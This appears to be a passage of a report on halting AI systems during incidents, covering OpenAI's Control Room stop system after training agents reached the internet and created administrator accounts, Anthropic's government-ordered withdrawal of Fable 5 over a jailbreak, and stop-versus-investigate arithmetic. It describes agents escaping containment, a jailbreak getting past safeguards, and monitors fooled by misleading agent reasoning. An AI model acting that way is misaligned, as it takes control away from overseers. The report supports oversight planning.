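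OpenAI's published conditions for restarting did not say who would judge whether the company had met them. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding basis for such decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power companies already use them. OpenAI wants developers to produce such documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on advanced models, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, but admits that it cannot yet make the documentation as rigorous as in those industries.

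A written safety case would help whoever approves a restart, because an incident can show which assumption in the safety case was wrong. In September, OpenAI could identify the wrong assumption as the one about internet access. Before the 7 July restart, writing down why the agents would not escape again might have exposed how little the company knew about that.

### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each new job an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. A monitor ends the job by telling Control Room to withdraw the permission, and the model then produces no more output for that job.

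A cancelled job can continue to produce output for up to 35 seconds after the instruction. The system stores permissions for a short time to cope with the number of requests, and the job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The control is in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. If the stop depended on that code, every team would have to install it correctly. Control Room also makes it easier to stop several evaluations at once, which OpenAI struggled to do in July. The Insider adds that the company continually checks whether any models are running outside the system.

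The 35 seconds begin after a person or a monitor triggers the stop. In September, deciding to stop accounted for most of the delay, so a faster switch alone would have saved little time. OpenAI has now removed the human decision in at least one situation. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If this automatic stop had been working on 20 September, the run would have ended before 10:03, though the agent would still have been online for about 12 minutes before the alert.

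Stopping a model's output does not undo what its agents have already done. For example, the administrator accounts that agents created in Artifactory could have remained after the agents' runs ended. Responders still have to isolate machines and revoke credentials, as they would after an intrusion by a human.

If Control Room breaks down, the models reject every request from research jobs until it recovers, a design known as failing closed. By November this applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The design prevents an attacker from keeping a run going by disabling Control Room, but it also means a fault in Control Room can halt research across the company. This risk is easier to accept at OpenAI than at Cloudflare, where a similar fault would take customers' websites offline, because OpenAI serves its customers through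 separate infrastructure with its own shutdown controls.

### The account of 18 November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, placed these measures in a wider plan that also covers incident response and disclosure. The plan divides a model's life into research, use inside the company and release to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and quick stops. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by the time the plan was published, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools.

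The automatic stop for internet access suits only the first stage. Once employees use a model in their work, they may let it browse the internet, change the company's code and read its internal messages. Internet access is then normal, so responders need to know what the model is doing with it. OpenAI says it relies more at this stage on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. These are harder to turn into a simple trigger, and staff will again have to judge whether an alert is false.

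OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case before any research job that uses agents can start, so whoever approves safety cases can prevent a run. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirement slows its releases.

### Plans at other developers

AI researchers had proposed emergency plans well before these incidents. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity and other industries to suggest what developers should do if a released model proves dangerous. The measures range from blocking particular users and limiting how often people can use a model to removing features or shutting the model down. Like the online services in earlier cases, a developer could therefore choose a narrow restriction before a broad one.

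The framework recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to prepare for incidents, and get customers to accept in advance that the developer may restrict a model. The last recommendation matters most for a business that has built its product on someone else's model and could suddenly lose access to it. The framework does not cover models that people can download and run themselves, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

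*Deployment Corrections* deals with dangers after a model is released, but OpenAI's July and September incidents happened during testing and training. A dedicated team with the authority to act might have helped OpenAI's staff, but preparing customers for an interruption would not have.

By the end of 2025 many developers had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded those of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the companies specified a level of capability at which they would pause development.

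The scores measure what companies had written down, so a developer with little in writing may still respond well in practice. The assessment looked for capability thresholds, which require executives to halt development when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, even if it has never misbehaved. OpenAI's 30-minute rule instead requires staff to halt one activity when an agent appears to be misbehaving, whatever its measured abilities. A company with only capability thresholds would have had no instructions for the person who began reviewing the alert at 10:05 on 20 September.

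## Anthropic, June 2026: a shutdown prompted by government

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. Anthropic acted because the US Department of Commerce had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the models, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its evaluations.

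Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Officials feared that a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, might give any Fable 5 user the abilities of Mythos 5.

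### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June.

Accounts differ on how that conversation came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the matter with the White House during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

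The times below are Eastern.

| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy warns senior officials |
| 12 June, morning | White House officials meet to discuss Fable 5 |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to a person close to the company |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
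| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's written order arrives |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

The 90-minute deadline is less certain than the rest. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) attributes it to an unnamed source at the company who described a phone call. If the source is right, the deadline passed almost three hours before the written order arrived, and Anthropic left the models running.

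The two sides also disagree about how much warning there was. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, while the person close to the company said the first request for Amodei came at about noon. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

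Amodei spoke for Anthropic in three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all safeguards. Anthropic did not say who gave the internal order to switch off the models.

### What the government ordered and what Anthropic chose

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, in the United States or abroad, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not American citizens, and it did not tell the company to shut anything down.

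Anthropic extended the shutdown to Americans because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This was reasonable, since a mistake about any user's nationality could have broken the law. Anthropic kept its other models running, so customers could still use the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic may have had more choice over Mythos 5, because it knew which organisations were using it. It could perhaps have kept the model available to those that could limit access to American staff, though they would have had little time to arrange this. On 26 June the Commerce Department took the simpler approach of exempting a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

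Fable 5 had no such list of users. To stop only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to verify its customers' nationality before the emergency. Its staff used a broader stop because nobody had prepared a narrower one, as happened at Twitter when responders could not quickly exempt weather offices.

### A law written for exports

The government used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

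Both are doubtful grounds for this order. Anthropic's customers send questions to its computers and receive answers, but never the model itself. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated similar remote access to software as outside its export rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

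The department could respond that access to a model might amount to releasing the technology, because a foreign developer could send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process known as distillation. But the export rules already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. That makes it difficult to argue that every answer is an export just because distillation is possible.

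The order relied on a law written for another purpose, so the people it covered did not match the risk. If Fable 5 could help criminals break into computers, an American criminal was as dangerous as a foreign one, but the order did not apply to Americans. It also barred harmless users abroad, such as a doctor in a British hospital. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which kept them from American criminals but also cut off its other American customers.

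### The case that the stop was prudent

The officials had serious reasons to worry on 12 June. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and only its safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing those abilities. At least five companies besides Amazon had also called officials about the model. A White House official said that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

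Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their conversations. Weeks earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company that they suspected of Chinese ties, and a source close to Anthropic said it quickly did so.

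Speed also mattered, because if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it while engineers argued about its importance. A short pause would have done customers little harm by comparison, since hardly any of them could have built a business around a model released three days earlier.

Anthropic also had an interest in judging the danger to be small. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to go public, so withdrawing its newest product would have been embarrassing and expensive. One source told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

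### The case that it was excessive

Later evidence suggests that the jailbreak posed little danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which remained available throughout, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Removing Fable 5 therefore did little to keep these abilities from attackers.

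Anthropic had a stake in that result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once and Future Fable 3*, describes the test as an artificial scenario in which the supposed jailbreak was a request to fix fake code. He still thinks the government needs the power to take such a model offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency.

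Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Their argument is strongest for Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from organisations that Anthropic had already trusted to use it with fewer safeguards. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos would have been a better reason to act, but the fitting response was to cut off the suspected user and check the others.

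### Weighing the losses against the danger

Anthropic did not quantify its customers' losses in either of its main statements. It said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure includes everyone who could use the model, whether or not they depended on it. The British MP Al Carns said British hospitals were piloting it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies whose software called the models automatically might suffer interruptions even if all their staff were American.

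One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The suit shows that the interruption mattered to at least one business, but not how much money that business lost.

How much harm the shutdown prevented is just as hard to measure. Officials published no example of an attack that used the bypass, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of such an attack causing harm. This lack of evidence does not prove the government wrong, because a successful shutdown would have prevented the attacks that could have justified it.

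A pause of a day or two was defensible given what officials knew, especially if they believed that the safeguards had failed. But Fable 5 stayed offline for more than eighteen days. The government needed better evidence to justify each further week, and had more time to collect it. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, came to agree that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers were able to establish this about the old safeguards early in the shutdown, much of the remaining delay was unnecessary.

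### Who could approve the restart

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but said only that the requirement would last until further notice. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials initially insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible for any current model. If they are right, Anthropic could not have restarted Fable 5 on those terms.

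Anthropic eventually settled the matter by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Anthropic sends those requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

In the letter that lifted the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on current and future models, and report malicious activity. DW reports that he kept the power to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The Commerce Department therefore gained a continuing say in how Anthropic ran its models, which it had lacked on 9 June.

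Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes scoring each one on four points:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools offer;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone can find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point and probably the second. It might score high on the third, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. The scale would have given the two sides a more precise question to argue about than whether a jailbreak had occurred.

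In its proposal, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A dispute about severity could therefore still leave a model running, as it did on the afternoon of 12 June. OpenAI's rule is to pause by default, so the burden is on justifying a decision to continue.

### Powers to order a stop

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to share new models with the government. The executive order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. That threat makes the system less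 voluntary than it looks, because developers have to consider it when deciding whether to cooperate.

According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also said the department had not put the order through interagency review and did not have to. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself.

Four members of the House of Representatives had asked for that assessment in June. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access and by what criteria.

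Legislation could settle these questions before the next emergency. OpenAI's July incident prompted the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), and the FRONTIER Act contains an emergency power. Any such law needs to define the danger that triggers an order and name the officials who can issue and end it.

The European Union already has a law for this purpose. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU, the Commission can also request measures to reduce that risk. Before making a request, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

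The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, too late for the Fable 5 dispute. The procedure gives a developer more opportunity to answer the evidence than Anthropic had. It is also likely to be slower, although the Commission can skip the dialogue when time is short.

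China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for. This places AI within the country's general system for public emergencies, which grades many emergencies by severity and makes higher levels of government responsible for the worse ones, much as a company calls in more senior staff for serious incidents.

Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Companies there therefore know in advance that the state can stop them, while Anthropic could only guess this from export law. But illegal content in China includes political speech that the government forbids, so officials can also use this power against a model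 that is inconvenient but not dangerous.

### Should the power lie outside the company?

The main argument for letting government order a shutdown is that the company bears the losses from stopping, while much of the harm from continuing falls on other people. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer first. In June, OpenAI let one evaluation run even though it had little to lose by stopping it. A company selling a popular product has far more reason to delay. Officials may also have intelligence about foreign attackers that the company lacks.

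But the company usually knows its system better. Anthropic could test Amazon's findings against a range of other models, and its engineers understood which safeguards the technique had bypassed. An official who hears the word "jailbreak" in a phone call may not know whether it means a minor gap or the failure of every protection. The official also has reason to assume the worst, because someone else bears the consequences of an unnecessary shutdown.

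Officials can also misuse the power. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute, but a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a solution might depend on an "attitude fix" by Anthropic. A company's attitude is a poor reason to keep its model offline. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

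Fear of misuse could also make companies less safe. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage developers from telling the government about their models. Amazon's report reached officials within days of Fable 5's release. A developer has less reason to invite outsiders to test its product if it expects such a report to get the product taken off the market.

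In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it follows a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. The administration's best argument against waiting for such a process is that an attack can spread in hours. A law could let a named official order an immediate stop that expires after a few days unless independent testers confirm the danger. Under such a law, Fable 5 would still have gone offline on 12 June, but the government would have had to show its evidence within the week to keep it offline.

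## How to set a threshold for stopping an automated system

Someone who receives an alert about an automated system can stop the system and then investigate, or investigate while it keeps running. A short calculation can weigh the waste of stopping for a false alert against the harm of letting a real problem continue, to show which choice is likely to do less damage. A company can do most of this calculation before an incident, when nobody is under pressure.

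### A rule for stopping first

The rule needs four estimates:

- p, the probability that the alert is real;
- h, the harm per hour if it is;
- t, the hours needed to check;
- C, the cost of an unnecessary stop.

If staff check first and the alert is real, the harm continues for t hours, so checking costs p × h × t on average. If they stop first and the alert is false, they lose C, so stopping costs (1 − p) × C on average. The cost of stopping for a real alert drops out, because staff would have to stop the system either way. Checking first is therefore cheaper only if:

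p × h × t < (1 − p) × C

Suppose a shop's automatic refund program starts paying out unusually large sums. Staff think there is a one in ten chance that it is malfunctioning and losing $1 million an hour, and they need half an hour to find out. Leaving it running while they check costs an average of 0.1 × $1,000,000 × 0.5, or $50,000.

If the program handles only refunds, customers can wait, and an unnecessary stop costs perhaps $20,000. Staff should stop the program before checking whether an alert is real, even though nine in ten such alerts are false. If the program also takes payments, an unnecessary stop might cost $200,000, so staff should check first.

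| Cost of an unnecessary stop | Average cost of stopping first | Average cost of checking first | Cheaper choice | Break-even checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $18,000 | $50,000 | Stop first | About 11 minutes |
| $200,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 | Check first | 1.8 hours |

The break-even time for checking whether an automated system is faulty is (1 − p) × C divided by p × h, where p is the probability that it is faulty, C is the loss from stopping a working system, and h is the harm a faulty system does per unit of time. If staff expect the check to take longer than that, they should stop the system first.

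If staff have spent ten minutes on a check and need two more, in principle only the remaining two should count. But people in the middle of an investigation tend to think they are nearly finished, so a fixed deadline such as OpenAI's 30 minutes is useful. One deadline cannot suit every system, however. Thirty minutes is too long for the refund program and much too short for the one that also takes payments.

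The rule treats C as a fixed sum, such as the cost of restarting a long computation. But sometimes the cost grows for as long as the system is off. If a stopped shop loses $40,000 of sales an hour, both sides of the comparison grow in proportion to the checking time, so the checking time doesn't affect the decision. Staff need only compare $100,000 an hour for leaving a suspect program on (p × h) with $36,000 an hour for switching it off.

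### When the rule misleads

Harm often accelerates. Suppose a fault costs $10,000 in its first ten minutes and the loss doubles in each ten minutes that follow. The total reaches $70,000 after half an hour and $630,000 after an hour. If the probability that the alert is real (p) is 0.1 and a needless stop costs $20,000 (C), checking for half an hour has an expected cost of $7,000, compared with $18,000 for stopping immediately. Checking for an hour has an expected cost of $63,000. Staff who assumed that losses would continue at $10,000 every ten minutes would estimate a loss of only $60,000 in the hour if the alert was real, or an expected cost of $6,000, and would keep checking. When losses mount within seconds, as at Knight Capital, only an automatic limit is fast enough.

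Other harm can't be measured by the hour. Once an intruder has copied a company's trade secrets, stopping the system won't get them back. Staff can allow for this by adding the expected loss from an irreversible event during the check to the cost of checking. With p at 0.1, a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss adds $1 million, which is more than either value of C. But that figure depends on a guess, and a large enough imagined disaster would justify stopping any system. A company can limit such guesses by listing in advance the few irreversible events it will treat this way.

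Staff seldom know p precisely, but they may not need to. The break-even probability is C / (C + h × t), which is about 4% for the refund program and about 29% for the program that also takes payments. Someone who thinks the chance of a real fault is between 5% and 20% can therefore stop the refund program and leave the other one running.

Stopping a system may also cause harm, as Cloudflare's kill switch did in December 2025. If stopping the refund program carries a 2% risk of an outage costing $5 million, C rises from $20,000 to $120,000. Stopping first then costs $108,000 on average, so checking first becomes the better choice. One reason to test a kill switch is that testing reduces this risk, which lets staff use the switch on weaker evidence.

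Both h and C should include losses to people outside the company. Some of those losses, such as those from a missed tornado warning, are hard to value in money, and a company that leaves them out will favour whichever choice is better for itself.

### Why a good detector can be wrong 99% of the time

The value of p depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real danger is among everything the detector examines. Suppose that 1 AI training run in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Over a million runs, it produces these results:

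| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous runs | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 safe runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are real. The detector is accurate, but safe runs are so common that the small share it flags by mistake far outnumbers the dangerous runs.

With p at 0.01 instead of 0.1, checking the refund program for half an hour costs $5,000 on average and stopping it costs $19,800, so staff should now check first. Raising p back to 0.1 would require a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, roughly a tenth of the original.

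A second detector of the same quality would help more. If both flag a run, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 50%, as long as their mistakes are independent. Two monitors that read the same written reasoning from an AI agent are not independent, because one misleading passage can fool both.

### How analysts handle false alarms

Reported rates of false alarms at real security centres vary widely. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Among the survey respondents who gave their own counts, one found a single real threat in every 100 alerts and another found 50 in 200.

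Most of the alarms behind the 99% estimate were what analysts call benign triggers, in which the detector correctly recognises a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate. One retailer set off a warning of a database attack whenever it sold a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting data. A more sensitive detector cannot tell that the activity is legitimate, because that requires knowing what the customer sells. The June alert at OpenAI was not a benign trigger, although it looked like one.

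Analysts also cannot check every alert. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on 115 million network alerts collected from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. If each alert took a minute to check, a day's alerts would require more than 160 people working eight-hour shifts.

Frequent false alarms make people slower to believe a true one and less willing to let software act. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target, which had installed a $1.6 million malware detector months earlier. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the detector found the malware and that analysts in Bangalore alerted a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Most security operations centres avoid automatic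 action that might disrupt business because they do not trust the alarms.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security centre assessed real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of cases correctly but hardly ever gave a correct justification. The percentage is rough because the sample was small, but the result suggests a problem with any rule that lets staff cancel a pause by writing down why an alert is false, because they may be right without being able to explain why. Asking for the reason is still worthwhile when a colleague has time to test it.

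### Delays after the diagnosis

Even after a correct decision, the harm continues until someone carries it out. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues at Microsoft examined 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams in *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022). In 30% of them, poor documentation, weak procedures or manual steps delayed the repair even after engineers had found the cause, according to Satarin's slides on the study (2023).

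Engineers ended nearly 80% of the incidents without correcting code or configuration. They often restored an earlier version, moved traffic or added capacity instead, which supports Google's practice of acting before anyone understands the fault. The sample covers one product and excludes about 35% of incidents because their written reviews were incomplete. The excluded incidents may have been managed worse than the rest.

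If harm is steady, a slow stop control adds the same loss whether staff stop the system immediately or check first, so it does not affect which choice leads to less harm. If harm accelerates, a slow control makes checking first more dangerous, because the extra minutes come when losses are highest. A company should measure how long each stop takes in practice and include that time when estimating how bad the harm could get.

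### AI agents that sort alerts

Companies now use AI agents to decide which alerts people see. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. One worked without the agent, one saw its verdicts and reasons, and one received emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent had sorted them.

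Analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of the gain came from letting the agent close emails it judged harmless without anyone reading them.

The agent made no mistakes on the original sample of 93 emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. When it wrongly called a malicious email safe, analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. When it wrongly called a safe email malicious, the two groups did about equally well.

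Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared. That may be reasonable for reported emails, which are numerous and each pose limited danger. But the analysts caught 54% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared, and automatic closure would have missed all of them. For an alert about an intruder or an escaping AI agent, catching half of the mistakes could well justify the analysts' time. Microsoft was also testing its own product, and the mistakes were artificial.

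A harder test gave much worse results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network that was under attack. AI agents received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack, and had to search the records before dismissing each alert or passing it to a person. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's work, and the agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on the method.

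The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own work did not help. One reviewing agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

The researchers then built a design in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges the dispute. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, because nobody might look at a dismissed alert again. This design missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to people.

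There are two reasons to be cautious about that success. First, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample, so a program that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed fewer attacks than the new design did. Second, attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the sample. The new design wrongly passed on about 1% of the harmless alerts, the same rate as the hypothetical detector above, so if only 1 alert in 10,000 were real, about 99% of its warnings would also be false.

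Requiring more evidence to dismiss an alert still makes sense. A needless check takes an analyst a few minutes, whereas a wrongly dismissed alert lets the harm continue until something else reveals it, which can take a long time. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for another alert-sorting system, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

### Matching each stop to a level of authority

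The break-even time also helps a company decide who should have the authority to stop a system. Staff can estimate it for each system in advance, then find the most senior person they can reliably reach within that time, even at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. For the refund program, 11 minutes is long enough to reach the on-call engineer but probably nobody else. For the program that also takes payments, staff have time to wake an executive. If the break-even time is too short for anyone to react, software has to stop the system.

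Urgency should not settle the matter alone. Stops that are easy to undo can sit at a lower level, and broad ones should sit higher. A workable assignment for an online service might look like this:

| Stop | Who may order it | Time available | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one job or cap the rate of an activity | Software, at a preset limit | Seconds | On-call responder, after recording the cause |
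| Disable one feature, isolate one machine or end one evaluation | On-call responder | Minutes | Incident commander |
| Take a region offline, revoke a shared key or pause all evaluations of one kind | Incident commander, or the on-call responder if the commander does not answer | Up to half an hour | A named senior manager |
| Shut down a whole service or withdraw an AI model | Executive, or the commander if waiting risks severe and irreversible harm | An hour or two | Executive, on written evidence that the danger has passed |

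Some stops are too urgent to wait for an executive but broad enough that an executive would normally decide. The best remedy is to build a narrower stop in advance. If that is impossible, the junior person should be able to order the broad stop, and an executive should then decide how long it lasts.

An automated stop needs a trigger that software can measure and a cost low enough that mistaken stops are acceptable. The detector in the earlier example would halt about 101 safe runs for every dangerous one. If a dangerous run causes $1 million of harm an hour and a check takes half an hour, stopping automatically is still worthwhile as long as an unnecessary pause costs less than about $5,000. Pausing one training run might cost less than that, but taking a service away from millions of customers would cost more.

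In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar distinction for catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, like the trading halts used when a stock market falls. For a system that actively resists control, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity. Each step requires higher authority, and none is relaxed until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

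The most drastic step he considers is shutting down infrastructure such as power supplies, which could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care. He generally rules out automatic triggers at that level because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe. The base-rate calculation supports him, since such emergencies are so rare that even an excellent detector's alarms would nearly always be false.

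The division is harder to apply at the start of an incident, when responders may not know whether the cause is an accident or an adversary. OpenAI's staff learned only the day after Artifactory failed that something had taken control of it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. A reasonable default is to use the quick stop first and not reset it until staff know which kind of problem they have.

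One trigger requires no estimate of probability. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that if operators lose the ability to shut down an AI system or roll it back, the system should not continue any action that affects safety until they restore that ability. The rule is strict, but every other threshold in the table depends on the stop working.

### A higher bar for restarting

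The same arithmetic applies to a restart, except that staff now know the danger was real and have to estimate the chance that the repair failed. If that chance is 30%, and a recurrence would cost $1 million an hour for half an hour, restarting has an expected loss of $150,000. An extra hour of testing that costs $40,000 in sales is well worth it if the test would expose a failed repair.

Time pressure is lower once the system is off, so there is less reason to leave the decision to restart with whoever is on duty. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that existed before the stop. He suggests restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and staying in it until staff have verified that the threat is gone.

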